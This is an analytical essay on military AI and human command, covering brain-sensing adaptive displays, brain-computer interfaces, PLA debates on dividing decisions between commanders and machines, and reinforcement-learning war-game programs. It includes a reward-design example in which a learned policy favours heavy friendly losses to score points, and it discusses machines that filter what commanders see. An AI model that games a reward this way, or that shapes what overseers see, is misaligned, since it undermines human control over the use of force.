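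In the first step of Honeywell's loop, electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG), and other electrodes record the heartbeat. Additional sensors track pupil width, the skin's electrical properties and the tension of a shoulder muscle.

Software then infers the person's state. One gauge, the engagement index, compares fast brain waves with slower ones:

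engagement = beta power ÷ (alpha power + theta power)

Beta waves tend to strengthen when a person concentrates, while alpha and theta waves are stronger when he is relaxed or drowsy. Another gauge measures the P300, a brain response that occurs about 300 milliseconds after a rare and relevant sound. Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues (2004), in *Closing the Loop of an Adaptive System with Cognitive State*, explain that this response weakens when a person is too absorbed in something else to notice the sound. The system therefore plays a tone before each message, and a strong response suggests that the listener has attention to spare.

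The 2005 version of the software combined the gauges using simple rules. It treated workload as high if any one of three gauges (engagement, arousal or stress) read high. It treated a message as understood only if the P300 gauge and one other gauge both indicated that it had been.

Next, the system changes the task or the display. A program called the Communications Scheduler played urgent messages aloud, with a more striking tone if necessary. It could turn less important ones into text or hold them back until the mission was over. The gauges then took new readings, and if these suggested that the platoon leader hadn't understood a message, the program repeated it.

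Twelve men tried an early version in a video game in 2004. On first hearing, they acknowledged 72.5 per cent of the messages that needed an answer. The program repeated 71.6 per cent of the messages they had missed, but also 23.7 per cent of those they had acknowledged. For every 100 such messages, it therefore made about 20 useful repetitions and 17 apparently needless ones. Dorneich and colleagues point out that some men may have acknowledged a message without understanding it, in which case repeating it was right.

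### An experiment in a virtual city

For the 2005 experiment, Honeywell recruited 14 men with average or better skill at shooting games. On a desktop computer, each man led a virtual platoon through a hostile city, once with the adaptive system and once without it. He had to follow a route, shoot enemies and answer many radio messages. Orders to halt at certain places came during firefights, and a man who missed an order walked into an ambush.

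With the system, the men responded correctly to 114 of 143 messages (79.7 per cent), compared with 57 (39.9 per cent) without it. They also answered 49 of 84 questions about the situation correctly, compared with 22. Their average time rose from 469 to 965 seconds, mainly because men who heard the orders to halt obeyed them. Enemies hit them about as often as before, and they didn't rate their workload as significantly lower.

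In a second task, each man had to return through unfamiliar streets while arranging a medical evacuation. A belt of small vibrating devices "tugged" him in the right direction, and software filled in the casualty data. The men walked into 5 ambushes with this help and 19 without it.

These effects are large, but the brain sensing may not have caused them, because the men had either both the aids and the sensing or neither. Honeywell didn't test the same aids switched on permanently or by a simple rule such as "hold back routine messages during a firefight". A belt that points the way would help most people in a strange city, even without brain sensing.

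The third task adds to this doubt. The men searched surveillance photographs for enemy soldiers for about half an hour, seeing a new picture every two seconds. When the sensors indicated that a man's attention was flagging, software drew boxes around possible targets. The men alone scored 66.2 per cent, the software alone 68 per cent, and the two together 85 per cent. Yet the unaided men did no worse at the end than at the start, so there was little sign of the lapse in attention that the sensors were meant to detect. If we treat the scores as the share of targets found, two observers whose misses are unrelated would together find 1 − 0.34 × 0.32, or 89 per cent. Adding the software as a second observer could therefore explain the whole gain.

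DARPA had four such teams. *DARPA Improving Warfighter Information Intake Under Stress* (Morrison, Kobus and Brown, 2006) called this phase "an unqualified success", with gains of 108 per cent for drivers of armoured vehicles, 241 per cent for drone controllers and 642 per cent for officers assigning cruise missiles to targets. Honeywell's figure of 380 per cent seems to come from the fall in ambushes from 19 to 5, since 19 is 3.8 times 5. The same fall could equally be reported as 74 per cent. Morrison and colleagues also concede that in several cases they couldn't tell whether the adaptation had helped, or only the better automation and interface.

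### From the desk to the helmet

Brain signals are much harder to measure in a soldier in the field than in someone at a desk, because muscles and swaying cables produce electrical noise that can hide the signals. Morrison and colleagues also report that the sensors took about an hour to fit, and calibration took another 10 to 45 minutes for each run. In roughly one participant in five, the relevant brain waves fell outside the frequency range that some teams' software was set to detect. The waves' frequencies also seemed to drift during a session.

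Honeywell replaced its 32 wired electrodes with six wireless ones, and its separate gauges with pattern-recognition software. Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues (2007), in *Iterative Experimental Design to Mature Cognitive State Classification Techniques from the Laboratory*, report that this software distinguished high workload from low with 83 to 95 per cent accuracy during exercises at an army test site. The standard of comparison was uncertain, because researchers cannot directly measure a soldier's true workload in a free exercise and have to rely on observers and the soldier's memory. Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues (2009), in *Augmented Cognition Transition*, then reached over 80 per cent with EEG alone under field conditions, compared with the 50 per cent that guessing would score if both states were equally common.

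By then the purpose had changed. The 2005 system altered the platoon leader's messages, but the field version reported his mental state to his commander as a symbol on a screen. That extends the commander's perception, but it makes the soldier one more thing he has to monitor. It also raises the question of consent, because a soldier under orders cannot easily refuse the sensors. A record of his lapses could affect his career long after the exercise.

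According to AFCEA, an American association for military communications, the army later shifted its focus from operations to collecting data in training. Henry Girolamo, who managed the work for the army, said experts first had to decide whether the information was good enough to make commanders change how they communicate with team leaders. *Technology impedances to augmented cognition* states that the approach could not become operational without better EEG and other sensors.

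Soldiers would still depend on the aids even if the sensors improved. Honeywell's designers had to keep the vibrating belt on until the wearer reached safety, even after his workload fell, because without it he would have been lost in streets he didn't know. A soldier who follows pulses on his skin probably learns less about the route than one who reads a map, and he will need that knowledge if the belt fails. Morrison and colleagues therefore wanted users to train to operate with degraded equipment.

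### What a neural interface can measure

An electrode inside the brain can pick up the impulses of single nerve cells, each of which lasts about a thousandth of a second. A scalp electrode picks up the blurred sum of very many cells, because the skull and scalp spread the signal. Near-infrared light can also track brain activity through the skull by detecting changes in blood oxygen. But the National Academies' *Human Performance Modification* (2012) describes the images as low-resolution and the light's penetration of an adult skull as modest. Blood flow also changes several seconds after the nerve cells fire, which is too slow for steering a vehicle.

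Engineers express an interface's bandwidth in bits per second. If a user picks one of N equally likely commands, and the machine reads him correctly with probability P, a common formula gives

bits per choice = log₂ N + P × log₂ P + (1 − P) × log₂ ((1 − P) ÷ (N − 1))

Each choice among 32 commands conveys 5 bits if there are no errors, and about 4 bits at 90 per cent accuracy. According to a paper from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, an interface must convey more than 5 to 10 bits per second and respond within 300 milliseconds to be useful for operating complex devices.

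In 2015 a team from Tsinghua University in Beijing and the University of California, San Diego, reported reading up to 5.3 bits per second from the brain through the scalp. The user looked at one of 40 characters on a screen, each flickering at its own rate, and software recognized that rate in his EEG. At one character per second, this is slower than ordinary typing, and it requires the user to keep looking at the screen.

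Implants do better. Neuralink, an American company, said in 2024 that its first patient had controlled a cursor at 8 bits per second, slightly slower than a healthy person using a mouse. A year earlier, a group at Stanford had decoded a paralysed woman's attempted speech at 62 words a minute, though about one word in four was wrong. These results matter a great deal to people who can't move or speak, but a soldier with working hands and voice would gain little from such an implant and would need brain surgery to get it. *Optical Noninvasive Brain–Computer Interface Development*, a paper from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), calls implanted electrodes "fundamentally incompatible" with use by able-bodied soldiers.

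### DARPA's attempt to avoid surgery

In March 2018, DARPA announced its Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme, N3, to develop a portable device that could read from and write to several points in a healthy person's brain at once (DARPA, 2018). DARPA's *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology* sets a target of 16 independent channels in 16 cubic millimetres of tissue, within 50 milliseconds. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Wants Brain Interfaces for Able-Bodied Warfighters* gives a stricter limit of 10 milliseconds for one cubic millimetre. DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) names the six organisations that received funding, including APL and the research company Battelle.

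The APL team built a holographic imaging system to detect movement in brain tissue, which deforms by tens of nanometres, roughly a thousandth of the width of a hair, when its cells are active. David Blodgett, who led the project, told Johns Hopkins APL that the two challenges were identifying a useful signal and recording it through the scalp and skull. The imaging system addressed the first. At the outset, Johns Hopkins APL had promised that people would use the finished interface to control an artificial limb, then a swarm of drones, and finally a cyber defence. Even then, Blodgett acknowledged that such methods might never detect single nerve cells.

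Battelle's method is "nonsurgical" only in a loose sense, since it requires injecting particles that convert between magnetic and electrical signals and using a magnet to guide them to the right part of the brain. In December 2020, Battelle announced that its team had entered the second of three phases, and that human trials would follow only if DARPA selected the team for the third (Battelle, 2020). Consent is a more serious problem here than with a headset, which a soldier can take off at the end of a mission.

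Firefox, a proposed 36-month programme, would also use light to detect the movement of nerve cells. DARPA writes that current experimental models have a single sensor channel and that their data quickly overwhelm conventional computers. N3's target was 16 channels, so optical sensing, at least, remains far short of that target.

Cochlear implants already send information into the nervous system by stimulating the auditory nerve of deaf people. They convey sound, but the technology is still far from being able to transmit a map or an order directly to the brain. An enemy who hacked a device that could do so would also gain a channel to the soldier's brain.

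### What Chinese laboratories have shown

Chinese laboratories have produced similar results. In March 2025, surgeons at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai, working with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, implanted flexible electrodes in a man who had lost all four limbs in an electrical accident. Within weeks he was playing chess and racing games on a computer. That year, a team from Tianjin and Tsinghua universities reported that volunteers had steered a drone using scalp electrodes and a decoding chip that adapted as their brain signals changed. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology have published work on EEG spelling systems since the early 2010s.

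None of this work shows a healthy soldier doing a military task better through an interface than with his hands. Chinese forecasts of "superman combatants" therefore rest on technology that nobody has publicly demonstrated. Secret research may have gone further, but its interfaces must also get signals through the skull.

### Person and machine as one unit

How much a device helps depends on the person using it, as the photograph search showed, so some researchers study the person and device together as a "joint cognitive system". An aircraft's crew and instruments, for instance, together keep track of the right landing speed, even if no pilot has memorized it. These researchers ask how well the whole system performs and focus less on how functions are divided between person and machine.

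Norlander (2026), in *Cognitive Superiority*, builds a theory of military command on this idea. He adopts the notion of extended cognition, in which people offload part of their thinking into devices, and joins it to a law that the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. A regulator must have at least as much variety as the thing it regulates. In its simplest form, the law says that

number of different outcomes ≥ kinds of disturbance ÷ kinds of response

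Suppose an enemy can attack in 12 ways, each of which needs its own countermeasure. A defender with 12 countermeasures can produce the same outcome, survival, every time. A defender with only three must accept at least four different outcomes, and some will be bad.

Norlander concludes that systems which follow fixed rules will fail "catastrophically" in complex wars, because they will meet cases the rules don't cover. He wants systems that revise their model of the world as they operate. Ashby's law only partly supports him, since a rule-based system with enough rules satisfies it, and an adaptive system can still learn the wrong lesson. The Phalanx gun can rely on fixed rules because its task is narrow. Ashby's law becomes a practical argument only after someone has counted the disturbances a system must handle, and Norlander doesn't do this for any real operation.

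Norlander's rule is that "only humans command", while both humans and machines control. Command includes authority and responsibility, and control is the continuous steering of a task. In the air-defence battery, an officer would decide what the battery may shoot at and why, and software could track the aircraft and assign the missiles. He therefore places the most important human oversight before the fight, when people choose targets and the conditions for engaging them. This has the same difficulty as the Chinese plan to have people both write the rules and make the final judgment.

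He bases the rule on the claim that creativity and anticipation are distinctly human. This is hard to reconcile with his own statement that autonomous agents anticipate future states from internal models. *Hybrid Cognitive Capabilities in EDGE Operations*, an earlier paper on the same concept of operations, proposed a form of command for both human and artificial agents. Responsibility is a firmer basis for the rule. As Norlander notes, criminal law requires a conscious intent behind the act, and nobody can put software on trial. On this basis, the rule determines who must answer for the result, and it would still apply if machines came to anticipate better than people.

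Norlander reports no experiment. Honeywell's photograph search is some evidence for treating person and machine as one unit, since together they scored 85 per cent and neither scored above 70 per cent alone, but it doesn't test his architecture. A test would require giving similar crews a rule-based system and an adaptive one, confronting both with situations the designers hadn't foreseen, and comparing the failures.

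### Extended or steered

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember. They argue that his notebook is part of his memory because he always carries it, finds things in it easily and trusts it automatically. A commander's screen could meet the same conditions, but Otto chose what went into his notebook, while software written by other people determines what appears on the screen. The automatic trust that helps make the notebook part of Otto's mind is also close to automation bias when the machine is wrong.

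Suppose that the screen is a commander's only source of news. Information theory then sets a limit:

what he can learn about the battle ≤ what the screen contains about the battle

His training may help him notice an implausible picture, but it won't help him with one that is plausible and false. If the program wrongly files one urgent message in ten as routine and holds it back, he sees a calm, consistent situation and feels well informed.

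Honeywell's program held messages back when the platoon leader's workload was high. An enemy might therefore have been able to keep some messages from him without breaking into any computer, by staging a noisy feint that raised his pulse.

A person who sees only through instruments isn't necessarily being steered by a machine. The captain of a submerged submarine knows the sea almost entirely through sonar, and he is plainly better off with it. His crew can check the sonar for errors by listening to the raw sound and comparing it with a chart and with what they know of the sonar's faults. A platoon leader can also check what the program shows him if he can call up the messages it held back or send a scout to look.

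Such checks take time and require people who can still read a map or a raw report, skills that fade without practice. A force that buys the machine to gain speed will be tempted to give up both the checks and the practice. If it did, its commander would still issue the orders, but whoever chooses what appears on his screen would already have decided most of them.

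## 2017 to 2021: Chinese theorists divide decisions between commander and machine

Once software chooses what a commander sees, the next step is for it to propose what he should do. From 2017 Chinese theorists argued in print about how far this should go, though most of the machines they discussed did not yet exist. In November of that year, a month after Xi Jinping called for an intelligent military, Zhang Fengpo published "Military intelligence must give prominence to the role of people". 謝游麟 (2020) cites it in *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示*, a study for Taiwan's air force journal, and judges that the PLA was still at an early stage of watching, exploring and testing.

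### The command brain

According to Iida, Xu Chunlei and two co-authors wrote in PLA Daily in January 2020 that the command systems of informatized war were external tools of the brain, which collected, processed and transmitted information while the commander did the thinking. In intelligentized war, AI would make the system an extension of the commander's brain. They called this system a "command brain" (指挥大脑) and said it would merge with the human brain so that person and machine decided together.

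The idea of a machine "brain" was older. Wang and Liu (2016), in *Combat decision-making in cloud war based on neural networks*, simulated air battles in which neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) assisted the commander before he made the real decision. They proposed to develop this into a "Decision-Making Brain" for air combat. Their program was an adviser, but Xu's command brain takes part in the decision. A phrase like "deciding together" doesn't specify who commands when the two brains disagree. Xu seems to have wanted to give machines a share in decisions without diminishing the human role, since he also co-wrote the companion article on war's constants, which stresses the importance of people.

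Li Minghai, the National Defence University professor, went further in January 2019. He expected "human decisions" to give way to "intelligentized decisions", of which he distinguished three types:

- In human-machine decisions, each side does what it is good at. People are creative and flexible, so they make the high-level decisions that require some artistry. Machines are fast and precise and do not tire, so they process the data.
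- In "cloud brain" decisions, a network connects widely dispersed units, gathers their information and plays a central part in commanding them. If a cyberattack damages the network, it quickly reconfigures itself and can still make decisions.
- In neural-network decisions, AI deepens its self-awareness and makes strategic decisions without any human involvement.

Li made the last type conditional on further progress in the technology. He wanted people to stay in charge of high-level decisions because he thought they made such decisions better than machines. If a machine acquired the necessary artistry, his argument would support giving those decisions to the machine.

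In *China National Defense Daily* in February 2019, Dong Jianmin argued that the brain and senses cannot take in large volumes of rapidly changing battle information, so a commander who relies only on himself decides too late. Dong thought the vertical chain from high command to field units would no longer work. He wanted a support system that would automatically prompt the commander when a decision was due, leaving him to make it based on the system's latest analysis.

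A year later, PLA Daily (2020) described the change as a move from "people in the loop" in informatized war to "data in the loop" in intelligentized war. The slogan suggests a much broader change than the article describes. The article is mainly about intelligence work such as cleaning data and recognizing patterns, where machines would go from assisting people to doing the work with people's assistance. Iida found no settled term for the new arrangement in command. Some authors wrote of "joint" decisions and others of "mixed" ones, and he takes this as a sign that they had not agreed on the substance.

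### Authority by level

In PLA Daily in April 2019, Yuan Yun and two colleagues from the Academy of Military Science made the most practical proposal. They divided command into the three levels that most armed forces use: tactics, which concerns single fights; the campaign, which is a series of operations towards one goal; and strategy, which concerns the war as a whole.

| Level | Decisions they mention | Role of AI |
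|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Choosing targets and permitting attacks, for example in air, missile and network defence | Central, with authority to command |
| Campaign | Planning operations, assigning duties, choosing targets, allocating resources | Holds part of the authority |
| Strategic | Personnel, when to start and end combat, control of weapons that can cause mass casualties | Assists only |

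They favored handing tactical decisions to machines because they thought people would react too slowly and cause failures of command. They believed this transfer was already accelerating. At the campaign level, they expected AI to save resources and speed up planning. At the strategic level, they wanted people to keep the final decision even if AI improved rapidly. This commitment is firmer than Li's because it does not depend on what machines can do.

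Yuan and his colleagues also made exceptions at the tactical level, where they said people should take direct command if an operation is politically sensitive, has special objectives or takes place in a complex environment.

The scheme works well as long as the more important decisions are less urgent. A battery has seconds to decide whether to shoot at a drone, but a mistake usually wastes only one missile. A mistaken decision to go to war or stay out of it may destroy the country, but the government has days or weeks to make it. Some decisions, however, are both urgent and important. If a radar shows what may be a nuclear missile, the need for speed favours letting the machine decide, but the rule about mass-casualty weapons requires a person to decide on any retaliation.

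Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces defended the human role at every level, writing in April 2019 that people remain the decisive factor because only they are capable of subjective action. He argued that big data and deep learning are products of human wisdom and cannot surpass human creativity or flexibility. He therefore called people the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare" and said they keep the core position in the OODA loop.

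Wang's argument has a gap, because people can build a machine that outdoes them, and AlphaGo had already beaten the best Go players. Wang's conclusion also allows for a great deal of automation, since a designer of war could be decisive in Wang's sense without approving any of the shots fired. Li Fenglei, who worked for a state-owned missile manufacturer, predicted "machine-led warfare" in 2018 but still expected people in the rear to decide strategy and command the campaign.

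### A survey of 52 articles

Pollpeter and Kerrigan examined 52 articles that Chinese authors published between October 2017 and December 2020. Most authors who discussed whether people or machines would control decisions expected people to remain in control. A minority expected machines to replace people completely, and authors disagreed about which levels of command could leave decisions to machines.

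Iida, who relied largely on PLA Daily, similarly found a "firmly entrenched view" that people should have the final say at high levels, but no consensus on how to divide the work at lower levels. The two studies probably drew on some of the same articles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent surveys. Both also measure what writers published in a controlled press, where an officer who thought the machine should decide on war and peace would have had good reason to keep quiet. The survey is therefore fair evidence of which opinions were respectable among Chinese military writers, but it is a poor guide to what the PLA would do in a war.

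Pollpeter and Kerrigan report that the defenders of human control argued on Marxist and Maoist grounds. The Marxist argument, which Wang also makes, is that a machine is a product of human labour and an instrument of human purposes, however clever it is. The Maoist argument dates from 1938, when Mao Zedong wrote in *On Protracted War* that weapons matter but people decide the outcome. PLA Daily (2023) repeated the principle in an article on People's War.

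This seems to conflict with the theory that war passes through stages, which relies on Engels's remark that technology forces new tactics on commanders. An author can reconcile the two by saying that technology determines how armies fight and people determine who wins. But Mao led a poorly armed force against a better armed one, and by "people" he meant the masses whom the Party could mobilize and their will to fight. PLA Daily made the point in 2023 under the heading of relying on the masses. Mao's principle therefore does not settle whether an officer has to approve a launch, because a population can be fully mobilized behind a battery that fires without human approval.

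### The Party's interest in command

The Party has a more direct reason to care who decides. Mao's rule that "the Party commands the gun" is still official doctrine. In most units a political commissar shares leadership with the commander, and a Party committee makes the important decisions collectively. A committee decides more slowly than a single officer, so it would be even less able to keep up with a battle that moves too fast for one officer to think.

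Chinese authors rarely put it this way, and most write about "people" and "machines" without mentioning the Party. Pollpeter and Kerrigan come closest when they note that AI could weaken political indoctrination. This might worry the Party because it has spent decades teaching soldiers to be loyal and cannot use the same methods on drones.

But software could also appeal to the leadership, because it has no ambitions, does not take bribes and will not refuse to fire on a crowd. A leader who distrusts his generals might prefer a program that carries out his orders literally, provided that he trusts the people who write and maintain it. The Party thus has an interest in keeping command at the top, but not necessarily in keeping a lieutenant in the loop. The scheme of Yuan and his colleagues would suit this interest rather well, because it reserves decisions about appointments, the start and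 end of combat and the most destructive weapons for people, and lets machines take over from junior officers. The link to the Party's interest is an inference from the scheme, which Yuan and his colleagues justified by reaction time and political sensitivity.

### The argument from speed

Speed is the main argument against leaving people in charge. PLA Daily (2021) listed how long an OODA cycle took in successive wars: about three days in the Gulf in 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan used armed drones against Armenian forces, finding and striking a target had become almost simultaneous. The newspaper concluded that war was entering an age of "instant kills", in which decisions based on a commander's experience alone look slow.

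The series probably compares different things. Three days is roughly what the 1991 coalition needed to plan and carry out a day's air missions with hundreds of aircraft. The 2020 figure describes a single drone whose operator sees a vehicle and fires at it. A pilot in 1991 who saw a tank could also attack it within minutes, and a headquarters in 2020 still took much longer to plan an offensive. Some kinds of attack have become much faster, but the list does not show that command as a whole has sped up several hundredfold.

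American officers have made the same argument. John Allen and Amir Husain (2018), in *AI Will Change the Balance of Power*, predicted a "hyperwar" fought at a speed nobody can fully foresee. The first head of the US Army's Futures Command defined "decision dominance" as a commander's ability to sense, understand, decide, act and assess faster than any enemy. Harry Tunnell (2022) quotes him in *Command Post Automation* and complains that command posts are nowhere near this goal. Despite having computers, staffs still manage important work through obscure manual procedures. The US Army's *Mission command on semi automatic* proposes automating such routine tasks, which could save minutes or even hours.

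That aim leaves the commander's own work alone, but an example with invented numbers shows why it may lead to larger changes. Suppose a headquarters attacks one target at a time and starts each step when the previous one ends.

| Step | Staff work by people | Staff work by software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Staff work | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Commander's decision | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
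| Firing | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Total | 40 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Commander's share | 12.5% | 45% |

The commander takes five minutes in both cases. In the first case the staff cause most of the delay, so anyone who wants a faster cycle will look at them. In the second the commander is the largest source of delay, and cutting him out would reduce the total from 11 minutes to 6, a bigger saving than any other change could make. If engineers then shortened sensing and firing to one minute each, the total with the commander would be 8 minutes and his share would rise to 62.5 per cent. Automating everything else therefore creates pressure to automate the commander's role, even if nobody planned to.

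A headquarters that was content with 40 minutes could resist this pressure and use the 29 minutes it has saved to let the commander think for 34 minutes instead of five. It will want to cut his five minutes only if a faster attack is worth more than his contribution, which depends on the enemy and the target.

The commander's contribution may also have grown, because in the fast cycle he may be the first person to look at the plan. In the slow cycle, several officers spent half an hour on it before he saw it, and one of them might have noticed that the "headquarters" on the list was a hospital. He still has five minutes to review the plan, but he must now catch the errors his staff used to catch.

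### When a faster cycle wins

Faster decisions help when a deadline falls between the two cycle times. Suppose an enemy missile launcher needs 15 minutes to pack up and leave after firing. A headquarters that takes 11 minutes will hit it, but one that takes 40 will be too late. Cutting the time from 11 minutes to 6 gains nothing, because the launcher is still there at 11. If the launcher can leave in eight minutes, the attack succeeds only without the commander's five minutes. The case for removing the commander from the decision is therefore strong for targets that leave, or missiles that arrive, within minutes, and weak for bridges, airfields and most headquarters.

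A faster cycle also produces mistakes more quickly:

wrong decisions per hour = (60 ÷ minutes per cycle) × share of decisions that are wrong

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one decision in ten is wrong when the commander checks the plan and one in five when nobody does. The headquarters then makes about 4.9 right and 0.5 wrong decisions an hour with him, and 8 right and 2 wrong without him. Removing him adds about three right decisions an hour and about one and a half wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong decision does less than about twice as much harm as a right one does good. That is easily true of wasting a shell, but not of firing a missile at an airliner. The result would be different if the software made fewer mistakes than the commander, which is possible for some tasks and has to be established by testing.

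The headquarters also needs time to learn from its mistakes. If it takes 15 minutes for the smoke to clear and a drone to report what a strike has hit, a headquarters on a six-minute cycle will launch two more strikes before it knows the result of the first. If the software has misidentified a column of refugees as a supply convoy, it will repeat the error twice. In a 40-minute cycle, the report arrives long before the next strike.

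An enemy can exploit haste. A PLA Daily (2020) article advising angry commanders to cool down for a few minutes or longer gave an example from the war between Chu and Han. The general Xiang Yu left Cao Jiu to hold the city of Chenggao and ordered him not to come out and fight. Liu Bang's soldiers stood below the walls and insulted Cao, waving banners that showed his name next to pictures of animals. Cao eventually became angry, led his army out and was defeated, and a faster OODA loop would only have made him lose sooner.

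The banners would not have affected a machine, which is a fair argument for using one, but other tricks can deceive it. *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, 張志威's article in Taiwan's navy journal about the PLA's computerized war games, recommends that Taiwan contaminate the data and use tactical decoys to defeat the PLA's software. If this worked, a faster decision loop would lead the side using it to act on false information sooner.

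### Orientation

John Boyd, whose loop both sides invoke, did not think speed was enough. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, points out that the familiar four-step circle is a simplification. Boyd's full version centres on orientation, which shapes what a person notices, decides and does, and the results change his orientation in turn. A commander who misunderstands the situation can go through the loop very fast and get further from the truth each time.

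One of Johnson's examples of this is a Soviet missile warning in September 1983. A computer system mistook sunlight reflected by clouds for launches and reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because the system reported only five missiles and he expected a real American attack to involve far more. A faster computer would have delivered the same false warning sooner. Petrov was right because he had an idea of how a nuclear war would begin that didn't come from the satellite.

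Johnson concludes that AI cannot replace people in such judgments and makes people more important. He argues that learning programs become less reliable where data are scarce, and there are no records of a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states to train them on. They would have to learn from simulations, which contain their designers' assumptions. He says people can infer the best explanation of something new and change their approach.

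Johnson's argument is persuasive about data but less so about people. No general has experience of a nuclear exchange either, and Johnson admits that human intuition often produces biases and blind spots. He was also writing in mid-2022 about "static, pre-defined" algorithms for narrow tasks. Programs have since become much more flexible, so his claim about what machines cannot do has held up less well than his point that speed is useless without a correct picture of the situation.

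Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) make a related argument for the US National Defense University in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*. They expect advantage in contests over opinion and behaviour to come less from speeding up individual decision cycles than from keeping the institution's understanding of its surroundings up to date. The situation in these contests keeps changing while a staff decides what to do. In the usual cycle the staff observes at the beginning, so its picture may be out of date when the order goes out.

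The invented headquarters shows how a good link between observation and action can matter more than a faster decision. If it observes a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour only once and fires nine minutes later, after staff work and the commander's decision, the truck will be six kilometres away. A headquarters that takes 40 minutes but keeps a drone above the truck can still hit it.

Murray and colleagues would let machines observe, orient and act under human supervision. People would set the commander's intent and the criteria for attack, and would directly control the decision itself. They write that letting machines decide would improve synchronization but sacrifice accountability for the use of force. But their design gives the machine much of the orientation, which Johnson, following Boyd, thinks is the step that most needs a person. They present no experiment showing that the deciding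 officer would notice when the machine's interpretation was wrong.

Two of the same authors, Annett and Giordano (2025), had earlier pointed out in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* that autonomy in particular functions does not make a whole system autonomous. By the same reasoning, a whole system is not under human control just because a human performs one of its functions.

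### Tactical decisions with strategic effects

The division by levels assumes that tactical decisions have only tactical consequences. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter pilot flew close to an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan and collided with it. He died, the damaged American aircraft landed on Hainan, and China held its crew of 24 for 11 days while the two governments argued over an apology. The pilot's decision about how close to fly was tactical and nobody had fired a shot, but the same collision during a crisis over Taiwan might have started a war.

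Yuan and his colleagues tried to cover such cases with their exception for politically sensitive operations, but someone must first recognize that a case is sensitive. If an officer checks every engagement, the battery loses the speed that automation was meant to provide. If the software checks instead, it controls which decisions reach people, and it has to assess politics as well as radar tracks. A commander can declare an area sensitive in advance, but the collision near Hainan happened during what both sides regarded as a routine flight.

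Johnson therefore doubts that confining AI to the tactical level would contain its effects. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and react to each other quickly. A small fault in such a system can spread before anyone understands it. Two automated air defences facing each other across a strait might form such a system if each treated the other's reaction as an attack.

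Software also blurs the levels of command, because generals who can watch a platoon on a screen are tempted to direct it themselves. Johnson expects this to leave junior officers with too little practice to take over when the connection fails. Those officers also have to judge in seconds whether a machine's recommendation fits the political aims of the war. Johnson quotes Boyd's warning that the "faster rhythm of the lower levels" must fit within the slower rhythm of the higher ones, or the whole loses cohesion. A machine that speeds up only the lower levels widens the gap between the two rhythms.

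The Chinese scholars Jia Zifang and Wang Dong are less worried. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (2020), they agree that AI speeds up Boyd's cycle and will spread decisions across networks at the tactical and campaign levels. But they argue that AI strengthens conventional deterrence between great powers and does not affect stability based on nuclear weapons. They may well be right that a faster air defence will not enable either side to destroy the other's nuclear forces. Even with those forces intact, though, two governments might be drawn into a war neither had planned, which is the worry about Hainan.

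Li Minghai's circle hoped that algorithms might even help to prevent this. China Brief's *The “Algorithm Game” and Its Implications for Chinese War Control* (2019) connects his idea of an "algorithm game", in which the side with better algorithms wins, to the PLA's concept of war control, the ambition to determine how large a war becomes and when it ends. Algorithms could help a leader do this if they better predicted how an opponent would react. But the opponent also needs time to recognise that a strike is limited and to decide not to escalate. If the opponent's defences respond automatically within minutes, the war may have grown before the government has discussed what the strike meant.

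## 2017 to 2026: machines that do staff work, from war-game programs to language models

Since Chinese theorists began to argue about command brains, programmers in China and the United States have tried to automate the work a staff does between receiving a mission and issuing orders. The US Army divides this work into seven steps. In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) consider the sequence too slow for future wars. Most of the work consists of five tasks: assessing the situation, identifying missing information, drafting courses of action, comparing them and writing the orders. Programmers have now written software for all five, but most published measurements are of drafting, which is the easiest to time.

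### Programs that learned by playing games

Before language models, the likeliest candidates for a command brain were programs that played games. Many of them used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of choosing each possible action in each situation. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected score:

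expected score = average over many games of (r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …)

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the points the program wins or loses at each step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early points count slightly more than late ones. The program starts by acting almost at random. After each game it raises the probability of actions that earned more points than it predicted and lowers the probability of the others. After many thousands of games it may play very well without anyone having programmed a strategy into it.

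The points a program receives determine what it learns. The US Army Research Laboratory used a modified version of the video game StarCraft II in which 16 friendly units had to cross a river and defeat 17 enemy units. In *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), a program gained 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed. It lost 10 for each retreat over a bridge and each of its units that the enemy destroyed.

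Suppose one policy gets all 16 units across and destroys all 17 enemy units, but loses 12 of its own. Leaving γ aside, it scores 160 + 170 − 120 = 210. A more careful policy that gets 10 units across, destroys 10 enemy units and loses none scores 200. Training would favor the first policy, although few commanders would willingly lose three quarters of their force. The score also leaves out civilians, ammunition and whether the army has to fight again the next day.

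In September 2017 CASIA-Prophet, a program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reportedly beat human teams by seven games to one in a national war-gaming contest. Its game was closer to an officer's work than the Go that AlphaGo played, because military units moved over terrain and fired at each other, though movement and the effects of fire still followed fixed rules. The PLA has its own war-game system, War Skull, whose second version appeared in 2020 and can adapt its strategy to different opponents. Defense One (2025) reports that War Skull's value in real combat remains uncertain, partly because complex situations produce behaviour that is hard to predict.

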